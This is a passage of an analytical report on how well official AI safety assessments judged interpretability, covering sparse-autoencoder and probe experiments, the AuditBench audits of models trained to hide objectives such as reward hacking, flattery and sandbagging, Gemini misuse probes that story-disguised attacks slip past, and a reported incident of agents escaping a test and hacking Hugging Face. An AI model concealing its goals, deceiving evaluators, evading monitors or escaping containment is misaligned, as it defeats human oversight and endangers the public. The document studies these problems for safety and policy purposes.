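The wording in 2026 fits this difference. Casper helped write both documents, but the Report used "rarely competitive" in February and the Consensus used "unclear" in July. The need for broad agreement may have softened the Consensus's verdict. But its contributors also had newer evidence, including reports that AI companies were using interpretability, which could justify a milder judgement on its own.

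The UK institute provides a better comparison. Its May 2026 study had five authors, who did not need a hundred people to agree, and they also judged that advanced white-box methods were not ready. The caution about advanced techniques is therefore unlikely to come only from drafting by consensus, though the vagueness of "unclear" may.

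## Does the experimental record support the verdicts?

Experiments published since late 2024 mostly support the official caution about interpretability, but the results differ more between techniques than the assessments suggest. Sparse autoencoders have usually lost to simpler methods in direct comparisons. Simple probes have worked well enough for Google to use them in Gemini, its flagship AI model, though it uses them mainly because they take little compute to run.

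### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Researchers cannot check a sparse autoencoder's features against a known answer, so they test whether the features help with another task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) did this with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one statement follows from another. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model, and trained probes on the activations at the last token.

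The ordinary probes used the activations directly. For the autoencoder probes, the researchers first ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between the two classes:

difference for feature *i* = | average of *a*ᵢ in class 1 − average of *a*ᵢ in class 0 |

The researchers trained a probe on only the top 16 or 128 features, out of as many as a million. They expected this to help when data was poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

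A researcher who tries many autoencoders and reports the best test score will find some that do well by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked a method for each task using separate validation data and only then looked at the test score. They compared picking from five ordinary methods with picking from those five plus autoencoder probes. When training data was plentiful and balanced, they picked an autoencoder probe from the larger set on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the larger set did slightly worse overall.

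The autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement in harder conditions, where the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or mislabelled up to half of the training examples. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language, ordinary probes often generalised better. The team replicated its core results on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

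Autoencoders had also looked promising for spotting faults in datasets, but the team got similar results with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the findings as "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months earlier. This is a reason to be wary of early successes in which a new technique was compared with weak alternatives.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task more relevant to safety. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some requests contained harmful text but were innocent, such as one that asked only for a word count.

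An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This probe did worse on the unfamiliar examples too, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information about harmful intent. That is a problem of faithfulness as well as usefulness. However, the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the researchers had used them to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, and had removed these differences before training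 any of the probes.

After this and similar results, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not abandon the technique. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its open models. Building the tools involved training more than a trillion parameters.

### Can the features control a model?

The experiments above tested whether features can detect something. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering. The harshest sentence on interpretability in the 2026 International AI Safety Report is based on this study. It compared about a dozen methods on two sizes of Gemma model, using 500 concepts taken from the published labels of autoencoder features.

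They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for use of the concept (*c*), relevance to the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*), and the researchers combined the ratings as a harmonic mean:

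score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

A method that forces the concept into every sentence but produces gibberish therefore scores close to zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
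| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest white-box methods, subtracts the average activations without a concept from the average activations with it and uses the result as a direction. It beat the autoencoders at both detection and steering. Linear probes were excellent at detection but steered worse than the autoencoders, so the title's claim that "even simple baselines" win holds for only some of them.

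A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so the synthetic test texts must have been fairly easy to tell apart. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, instead of relying on the published label, the autoencoder's detection score rose to 0.917. Much of its failure at detection therefore came from bad labels. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, where the score fell slightly to 0.157.

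Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that steering, too, could work with better labels. They labelled features with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on posts with that tag and seldom on others. They kept only the best matches and chose a steering strength for each one. On several sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. Features with the old labels did about as badly as before.

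This weakens the case against autoencoders but does not overturn it. Some features have the effect their labels suggest, which is evidence of a causal role. But Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features that best matched a tag, so their result does not show that an engineer who needs to control a particular behaviour will find a feature for it. They also described steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it more useful for research than for products.

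Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* also reports a positive result for detection. Goodfire trained autoencoder probes on synthetic examples to find personal information in the data of AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. These probes generalised to real data much better than other probes did. This is a single task, and Goodfire is an interpretability company with an interest in the outcome. But Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage for autoencoders on this type of task, and the Rakuten result suggests they may still be worth trying where training data differs from real use.

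The negative studies are not fully independent of each other or of the official assessments. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the 113-task study and the Google DeepMind one. Max Tegmark, who sat on the planning committee of the first Singapore Consensus, co-wrote the 113-task study. All three studies relied mainly on the same set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, so any faults in that set could affect all three. However, Rajamanoharan and Nanda had helped build those autoencoders and had good reason to want them to work.

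### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditing is arguably a fairer test of interpretability, because an auditor does not know in advance what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

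The game showed that people can uncover a concealed objective, but not that they need interpretability to do so. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game, and concluded that understanding a model's training data without interpretability was easier than expected. Four teams are also too few to compare methods reliably, and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

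*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, and trained each model not to confess using one of two methods, one more effective than the other. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

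The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, for 896 trials per tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of trials with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which was black-box. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text.

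White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did three to four percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. Black-box tools also did poorly on these models. On the most difficult group of models, nine of the twelve tools reduced the success rate, and none improved it by more than 2.1 points.

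Two of the behaviours show what the tools contributed. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator noticed this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chat. Autoencoder features related to regulation and criticism of governments prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded 8 times. But two of the black-box tools led it to the same behaviour 15 times. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the investigator find this, but one black-box tool helped by making the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

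A tool could also find a relevant clue that the investigator failed to understand. In the model that cheated on programming tasks, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Steering a model towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, because the model often admitted to faults it did not have.

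Judging by these results, interpretability adds real evidence to an audit, but other methods can usually supply it too. A more capable investigator might use that evidence better. The implanted faults came from narrow training on a single base model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such faults may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally. They also point out that black-box access was not enough to find the sandbagging models in the UK institute's own game.

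### Probes in Gemini

The strongest evidence of practical use comes from monitoring. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because legitimate security engineers ask many of the same questions as attackers. The table compares a basic linear probe, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor that reads each request.

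| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary harmless request | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Misses a short attack request | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses an attack request in a very long prompt | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses an attack disguised as part of a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
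| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. Suppose ten tokens of an attack request score +5 each, and a million tokens of surrounding code score −1 each. The average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which here is +5. The researchers could also have trained a probe on long prompts, but in their experiments that training took 22 times the resources.

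On the overall measure, the selected probe performed nearly as well as the language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

This satisfies the fifth test of maturity, use in real decisions, better than anything else in the record. The probe's advantage over a behavioural method is mainly that it takes less compute, since a language model that reads the text can make much the same decisions. The probe doesn't explain how Gemini works. It also fails the fourth test, robustness, because it misses more than two in five of the disguised attacks. The language model misses about one in five, so monitors that read text are also vulnerable to attackers.

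The other practical use that the 2026 Singapore Consensus cites comes from an Anthropic system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model, where interpretability supplements alignment tests. This use could be more valuable than a monitor that takes little compute if interpretability exposed a fault that the behavioural tests had missed, or showed that a model had passed only because it recognised the test. However, the Consensus describes no case in which interpretability changed a decision.

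### Why a good probe can raise mostly false alarms

Harmful requests are rare, so a monitor with low error rates can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful conversations but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 9,999 false ones. In general, if a share *p* of conversations is harmful, the probe catches a share *s* of those, and it flags a share *f* of the rest, then

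share of alarms that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here, 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. For half of the alarms to be right, the probe could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless conversations.

If each alarm blocked a user, this probe would block more than a hundred innocent people for every harmful request it stopped. It is much more useful as a first stage, with a language model checking the 10,094 flagged conversations. These are about 1% of the total, so checking them costs about 1% as much as checking every conversation. If the language model also correctly flags 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are then correct, and a small team could review all 190.

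This calculation optimistically assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. The harmless conversations that a probe wrongly flags will often be difficult ones, such as a student's question about a famous hack. If the language model wrongly confirmed 14% of them, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with harmless security questions, about 1,400 false alarms would remain and only 6% of alarms would be right. The language model also can't recover anything the probe missed. If all 100 harmful requests were disguised as stories, a probe like the selected one would send only about 58 to the language model.

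Kramár and colleagues used a variation on this arrangement. They accepted the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain cases to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. A probe that is too inaccurate to use alone can therefore still make a monitoring system cheaper and more accurate.

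### The dispute over the field's prospects

Researchers who accept all these results still disagree about what they mean for interpretability. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues identify six research orientations, two of which are central to the dispute. Ambitious interpretability aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely. Pragmatic interpretability judges methods by their success on tasks that stand in for real safety problems.

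The argument for seeking a complete account of a model starts from the limits of behavioural tests. A model that deliberately deceives its developers may pass every test they devise, and a probe for deception has to be trained on examples of deception. With a complete account, researchers would need neither the tests nor the examples. They could check that nothing the model represents is dangerous, a plan some call enumerative safety. Sparse autoencoders seemed a step towards this because they produce features without labelled examples.

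Smith and colleagues doubted that autoencoders were bringing researchers closer to understanding a whole model, and doubted that a true set of concepts exists for autoencoders to find. They argued that if a technique will eventually let researchers understand a whole model, it should already let them do something new. Many useful jobs, such as working out why a model behaves strangely, may need only an approximate account of the model.

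Marks, who works at Anthropic, replied that the experiment on harmful intent did not test what its designers thought. Even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might lose to an ordinary probe, because the probe learns from labelled examples of the property the test measures. Another reader added that a model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the dataset, so a feature could describe the model faithfully and still score badly. The Google DeepMind researchers answered that they had changed their minds because of many failures, not only this one. They also thought such a large gap meant the autoencoder had missed something important.

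Marks also objected to counting probes as a success for interpretability. If engineers use a probe only to classify requests and never study the direction it has found, Marks would call it a baseline unrelated to interpretability. By that definition, linear probes outperforming autoencoders counts against the whole field, and the probes in Gemini do not count in its favour, though they do if interpretability is defined to include any white-box method.

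Despite this, Marks remained optimistic about a narrower use, supervising a model's reasoning where no data can separate good reasoning from bad. For example, a model that tells people what they already believe gives the same answers as an honest model whenever those people are right. Developers cannot collect examples where the two differ unless they know when people are wrong. Interpretability might distinguish the two mechanisms directly.

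The best demonstration Marks could offer was weaker than it had first seemed. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues had used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, since developers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

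Much of this disagreement depends on how well researchers must understand a model before that understanding is useful. If nearly all the benefit comes once they understand it almost completely, poor results from today's partial methods are weak evidence about the programme's final value, but if the benefit grows gradually, several years of poor results are a bad sign. Marks took the gradual view, writing that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. On that view the present record is a fair test, which makes it a risky position for anyone defending the field.

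Most of the recent evidence about companies' plans favours modest tools. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against a misaligned model: training it well, and limiting the damage if that fails. It treats interpretability as an "enabler" that can strengthen both, rather than a line of defence in itself. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards uses that could bring benefits within 18 months.

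Even supporters of modest tools do not always recommend white-box ones. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a researcher who worked on the Gemini probes wrote that a language model is usually a better classifier than a probe. Probes may be better where cost matters, or for detecting properties such as deception and awareness of being tested.

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues does not settle the dispute. They say it is unclear whether current mechanistic approaches are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. The risks they list for the field include false confidence from partial understanding and the diversion of resources from other safety work. Bengio was a senior adviser on the survey, so its agreement with the International AI Safety Report is not independent confirmation.

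### How the official statements hold up

The table shows how well eight official statements fit these experiments. A statement marked "dated" was reasonable when written but no longer describes the evidence well.

| Statement | Judgement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tools are "not consistently competitive" with simpler techniques (Report, May 2024) | Accurate | Later comparisons of autoencoders with probes and prompting |
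| There is "no clear barrier" to scaling up automated interpretability (Report, January 2025) | Dated | AI investigators often misused or misread white-box tools |
| Techniques that beat black-box baselines are still a research goal (Consensus, May 2025) | Accurate | Black-box tools were still the best in *AuditBench* |
| Interpretability is "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice" (Report, February 2026) | Accurate for autoencoders, too broad otherwise | *AxBench*; close results for the Gemini probes |
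| Interpretability has seen little use in production (Report, February 2026) | Depends on whether probes count | Google's deployment of probes |
| Monitors of internal computation lack robustness (Report, February 2026) | Accurate | Disguised attacks on the Gemini probes |
| Companies are starting to use simple probes, but advanced techniques are experimental (UK institute, May 2026) | Accurate | Probes in Gemini; mixed results in audits |
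| It is "unclear if and how much unique, practical value" new techniques offer (Consensus, July 2026) | Too vague to test | Different answers for different tasks |

The interim report of May 2024 did best for its time, because its experts identified the problem of baselines before most of these comparisons existed. The January 2025 edition dropped this criticism, which was one of the experts' best-founded. The strongest evidence for it appeared soon after, in *AxBench* that same month and in the work by Kantamneni and colleagues in February.

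The statement about automation is out of date because AI agents can now run interpretability tools at scale, which would have been hard to predict when it was written. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tools' raw output was too long and noisy for agents to use, and that output from autoencoders and activation oracles needed several stages of filtering. Even with good evidence, the agents did not always reach the correct conclusion. These problems may be temporary, since the study used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the most capable model available.

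The Report's evidence ended before December 2025, so its statement about use in production could not take account of the Gemini probes, which Kramár and colleagues described in January 2026, a month before the edition came out. The statement is still defensible because the Report lists monitors of internal computation separately from interpretability. But an official who read it in February 2026 could easily have concluded that nobody was using a model's activations to protect the public, when Google already was.

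The Consensus could have been more specific in July 2026. *AuditBench* and the Gemini study had both been available for months, with fairly clear results for two tasks. In audits of models with implanted faults, white-box tools added little to what black-box tools could do. Probes made it possible to monitor for cyberattacks with about the same accuracy using much less compute. Only the audits tested the new techniques that the Consensus was referring to, but their results would have supported a firmer judgement than "unclear".

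The Report's most prominent verdict is that techniques for explaining why a model produced "any given output" are "severely limited". This is harder to judge than any statement in the table, because none of these experiments measured how often researchers could explain an arbitrary output, and the experts did not say what success rate would be adequate. The verdict is probably true, but no result described here could have shown it to be false. The UK institute's 2025 statement that probes "may" help against sandbagging has the same weakness. To be testable, either claim would have needed to specify a task, a baseline and an acceptable error rate.

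## Did the assessments change what policymakers expected?

Public documents offer little evidence that the three assessments changed what policymakers expected of interpretability. The EU's code of practice does not require AI developers to use interpretability, and the US government called for research on it without citing any of the assessments. The British prime minister proposed an international agreement on AI safety without mentioning interpretability. An official assessment clearly reached a policymaker in November 2026, when the prime minister quoted a letter from the UK AI Security Institute to MPs, but the quoted passage was about the pace of AI development.

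### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be a law, code or strategy that cites one of the assessments on interpretability. A policymaker's account of changing their mind after reading an assessment could also be evidence. So could a change between drafts, if an early draft required companies to examine their models' activations, a later one dropped the requirement, and the drafters gave the International AI Safety Report's verdict as their reason.

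Shared wording is less conclusive, because many people describe AI in the same terms. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the Trump Administration (2025) wrote that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced "a specific output". The Report's key finding that January was similarly worded, referring to explaining "any given output". But the plan also describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood", and the summary of the Report's 2026 edition, published seven months after the plan, contains almost the same clause. The Report's experts presumably did not copy it from the White House. Both phrases were in general use, so an official could have picked them up almost anywhere. An unusual term, a particular statistic or a copied mistake would be much better evidence of borrowing.

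Timing is even weaker evidence of influence, because some edition of some assessment came out before almost any recent policy text. The editions of the Report came out just before the summits in Seoul, Paris and India, so a statement from any of these summits would follow an edition within weeks even if none of the negotiators had read it. Policy texts also take a long time to write. Participants in the EU process had until 15 January 2025 to comment on the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), about two weeks before the first full edition of the Report came out. The final code came out after that edition, but much of the work on it was already done by then. The drafters could still have read the interim report of May 2024.

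Documents can also resemble each other because the same people worked on both. Officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority helped coordinate the writing of the first Consensus, and the authority also publishes guidance for companies that use AI. If the guidance matched the Consensus, this might show only that the officials were consistent.

An assessment may have influenced policymakers even if they did not cite it. Legal texts cite few sources, and the UK institute can brief ministers in private, so its advice may leave no public record.

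### What the EU asked of developers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or humans losing control of a model. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how they can show that they comply. Leading AI companies have signed it, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

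The word "interpretability" does not appear in the Code's recitals, its commitments on analysing and reducing risks, or its list of risk sources, and these parts cite none of the three assessments. The drafters did name outside research, giving a report by RAND, an American research institute, on securing model weights as an example of relevant guidance.

The drafters did list a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among possible sources of systemic risk. But the methods they suggested for evaluating a model mostly examine its behaviour: sets of questions, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. Companies must also reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. The drafters suggested doing this by giving the model more computing power and better tools during the test,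 fine-tuning it, and improving the prompts. Two months earlier, the UK institute had named probes as a possible answer to the same problem.

The Code comes closest to interpretability in its rules on access. Teams that evaluate a model must have adequate access to it, including, "as appropriate", its activations, its chains of thought and its gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would alter its output. This addresses the lack of evaluator access that the Report described in January. However, the rules on access do not require teams to use white-box methods, so a team could have a model's activations and never train a probe on them. After a model's release, companies must also give some outside evaluators access to its chains of thought and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may provide this through an ordinary programming interface, which does not normally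 expose activations.

The Code's drafters paid more attention to written reasoning than to activations. Besides the rules on access, they suggested monitoring hidden chains of thought after release, filtering out training data that could make chains of thought unfaithful, and using new methods to make this reasoning transparent. The note for policymakers in the second edition of the Singapore Consensus has a similar emphasis, but it came out a year after the Code.

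The Code deals with the limits of evaluation partly through a safety margin. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to allow for the possibility that tests missed some of the model's capabilities and that people may get around its safeguards. The margin helps regulate models that nobody fully understands, and it works the same way whether or not interpretability is mature.

Some of the Report's authors also worked on the chapter. Bengio chaired one of the three working groups behind it, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the January 2025 edition, was a vice-chair of the same group. So was Nitarshan Rajkumar, whom the speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* describes as a co-founder of the UK institute. They knew the Report's conclusions without needing a citation. Their involvement is the most plausible way the Report could have shaped the Code, but it also makes the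 Report's own contribution almost impossible to isolate, because Bengio would probably have brought the same opinions to the working group if the Report had never existed.

A more ordinary explanation for the omission is that the Code sets goals and mostly leaves the choice of method to the companies, with lists of examples to help them. Companies commit to evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the drafters define as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. If a white-box method became the best way to detect deception, a company might have to adopt it even if the text stayed the same. The drafters also agreed that companies may use other means if these are at least as safe and more efficient. In the second draft, the working groups' chairs wrote that explaining their reasoning was one of their main priorities, yet the recitals to the final chapter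 give no reason for leaving interpretability out, perhaps because nobody thought one was needed.

### What British politicians asked for

In December 2026, the UK still had no dedicated AI law that could require interpretability. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government was seeking international agreement on safeguards first, although Parliament was pressing for stronger oversight at home. Evidence of what British politicians expected therefore has to come from their letters, speeches and proposals.

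MPs wrote one such letter after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), dated 4 September, science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the minister for AI whether companies had to report such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models robustly before release. The letter does not mention interpretability or any of the three assessments.

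The incident was an obvious occasion to ask about interpretability, because it raised the question of why the agents had behaved as they did. Onwurah asked instead about testing, containment and reporting, which a government can regulate without waiting for research. One letter about one incident is, however, a small sample of parliamentary opinion.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a broader proposal on 30 November. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

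- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The announcement does not mention interpretability, the Report or the Consensus, but its first guardrail describes a goal that many interpretability researchers share. White-box methods might help people tell when a model is going wrong, as might a chain-of-thought monitor or better tests, and the proposal allows any of these.

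Prime Minister Burnham relied on the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), which briefed him on the growing risks in a letter dated 29 November. He quoted its conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the letter's judgement that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

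Here a head of government cited an official scientific assessment to argue for a policy, which is the kind of evidence missing from the EU Code. This is evidence that the institute had influence, but not that its research agenda or its study of oversight did. The judgement about safety techniques also covers everything from training methods to content filters, so officials could learn little from it about interpretability in particular.

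The letter also shows how easily such influence can stay hidden. The public can read the institute's advice because Burnham asked it to publish the letter. If Burnham had kept it private, the announcement would have referred only in general terms to conversations with the institute and the leaders of AI companies.

Better evidence may come soon, because the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If the standards include a request for white-box evidence from developers, or a reason for omitting one, readers will be able to compare them directly with what the institute has written about the maturity of white-box methods.

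### Other people who shaped expectations

Policymakers also heard about interpretability from the companies that work on it. The most prominent argument came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which has one of the best-known interpretability teams. His April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, argues that many of the risks of AI, including deception, follow from the opacity of AI systems.

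Amodei hoped that researchers would eventually be able to scan a model for faults, much as doctors scan patients with MRI, then correct the faults with further training and scan again. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the company had found about 3% of them at most. He was still much more hopeful than the international experts had been three months earlier.

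| | International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Amodei, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | "Nascent", with severely limited explanations of outputs | "Nascent and undeveloped" as a way to examine models |
| Prospects | Unclear whether it will substantially inform training and testing | Reliable diagnosis of advanced models likely within 5 to 10 years |
| Target | None | Reliably detect most problems in models by 2027 |
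| What it might achieve | Partial understanding, but perhaps never guarantees | Possibly a systematic way to block all jailbreaks |
| Advice to governments | No specific policies | Disclosure rules and export controls on chips, but no mandate to use interpretability |

Amodei's essay and the Report agree about the current state of interpretability but disagree about how it will develop. Amodei also gave policymakers a date and a familiar comparison, which are probably easier to remember than the Report's qualified statements about unreliable techniques. A minister who expects interpretability to work soon is more likely to have got that idea from Amodei's essay than from any of the three assessments.

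However, Amodei also wrote in the essay that it made no sense to require companies to use interpretability at this stage, because it was not even clear what a law should ask them to do. He proposed that governments instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that companies could learn from one another and it would be clear which were behaving responsibly. An official who had read only this enthusiastic case for the field would therefore have had the same reason to avoid a mandate as one who had read the Report's sceptical passages.

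The EU Code resembles this proposal in some respects. Before putting a model on the market, companies have to send the EU's AI Office the results of all relevant evaluations, explain how they ran them, and describe their safeguards and the safeguards' limitations. A company that relied on interpretability in its evaluations would have to report that. But the drafting of the Code was well advanced by April 2025, so the resemblance is no better evidence of Amodei's influence than similar timing is of the Report's influence.

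Amodei had a commercial interest in interpretability. He wrote in his essay that Anthropic would try to use it to gain an advantage over competitors, especially in industries where customers will pay for explanations. Anthropic also has good access to government and did not need an essay to reach ministers. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, two days before announcing the Manchester Compact. In September, Onwurah had complained about a conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. These documents do not show whether anyone discussed interpretability.

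Researchers lobbied too, most visibly in the United States. Before the government published its plan, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and two other Stanford groups urged it to keep funding basic research, and named interpretability among the areas that would benefit. Researchers who seek public support have reason to present their field as both promising and unfinished, which is roughly how the three assessments describe interpretability. Policymakers could therefore have formed that impression from lobbying alone.

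The section of the US plan that calls for interpretability research cites none of the assessments. It argues that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by a Georgetown University research centre, also identifies this as the reason for the programme. Amodei had made a similar point about opacity keeping AI out of safety-critical settings, though defence officials could easily have thought of it themselves. IAPS, a think tank that had sent the government its own proposals for research priorities, welcomed the plan's attention to interpretability. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, uses a passage from an Anthropic blog post as its evidence that nobody fully understands these models.

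Some of policymakers' expectations predate all of these documents. Amodei mentions that the law already requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which prevents them from using models they cannot explain. A policymaker who asks for "explainability" may be thinking of this kind of rule rather than recent research on language models. The Code's reference to a lack of explainability could have come from such rules as easily as from the Report.

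### Restraint, or the same texts anyway?

The assessments may have discouraged regulators from accepting interpretability results as proof that a model was safe. By early 2025, companies had published striking demonstrations of features inside commercial models, and a regulator might have accepted such results as proof. The Report gave several reasons not to, and its chair and lead writer then helped to draft the most detailed rules for frontier developers in Europe. Broadly consistent with the Report, those rules give evaluators access to activations where appropriate but do not let a company substitute an interpretability result for other tests.

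It is also about what one would expect from people who had not. Suppose drafters who took account of the Report would leave out a requirement to use interpretability 95% of the time, and drafters who did not would leave it out 85% of the time. The omission then multiplies the odds that they took account of it by only

0.95 / 0.85 ≈ 1.12

Someone who started with even odds would end up about 53% confident. The figures are invented, but the second should be high because the Code prescribes few specific methods of any kind and even Amodei opposed a mandate.

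Two details of the Code count against the idea that its drafters were following the Report's judgements about maturity. The safety measures it lists are only examples, and companies may use other methods, but the examples include techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". The Report had found that nobody could yet provide useful guarantees for general-purpose AI, so if the drafters had left out interpretability because it was immature, they should have left out these techniques too. The drafters also suggested monitoring a model's inputs and outputs but did not mention monitoring its internal states, which the Report had judged could sometimes work and had discussed more favourably than other uses of a model's internals.

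These documents also don't show any policymaker who wanted to rely on interpretability and then decided against it. British politicians were responding to events, including the Hugging Face attack and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and the US government wanted AI it could use in defence. Policymakers would probably have written much the same about interpretability without the three assessments, though evidence of a private conversation or an abandoned proposal could change that conclusion.

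## Did the assessments move public funding?

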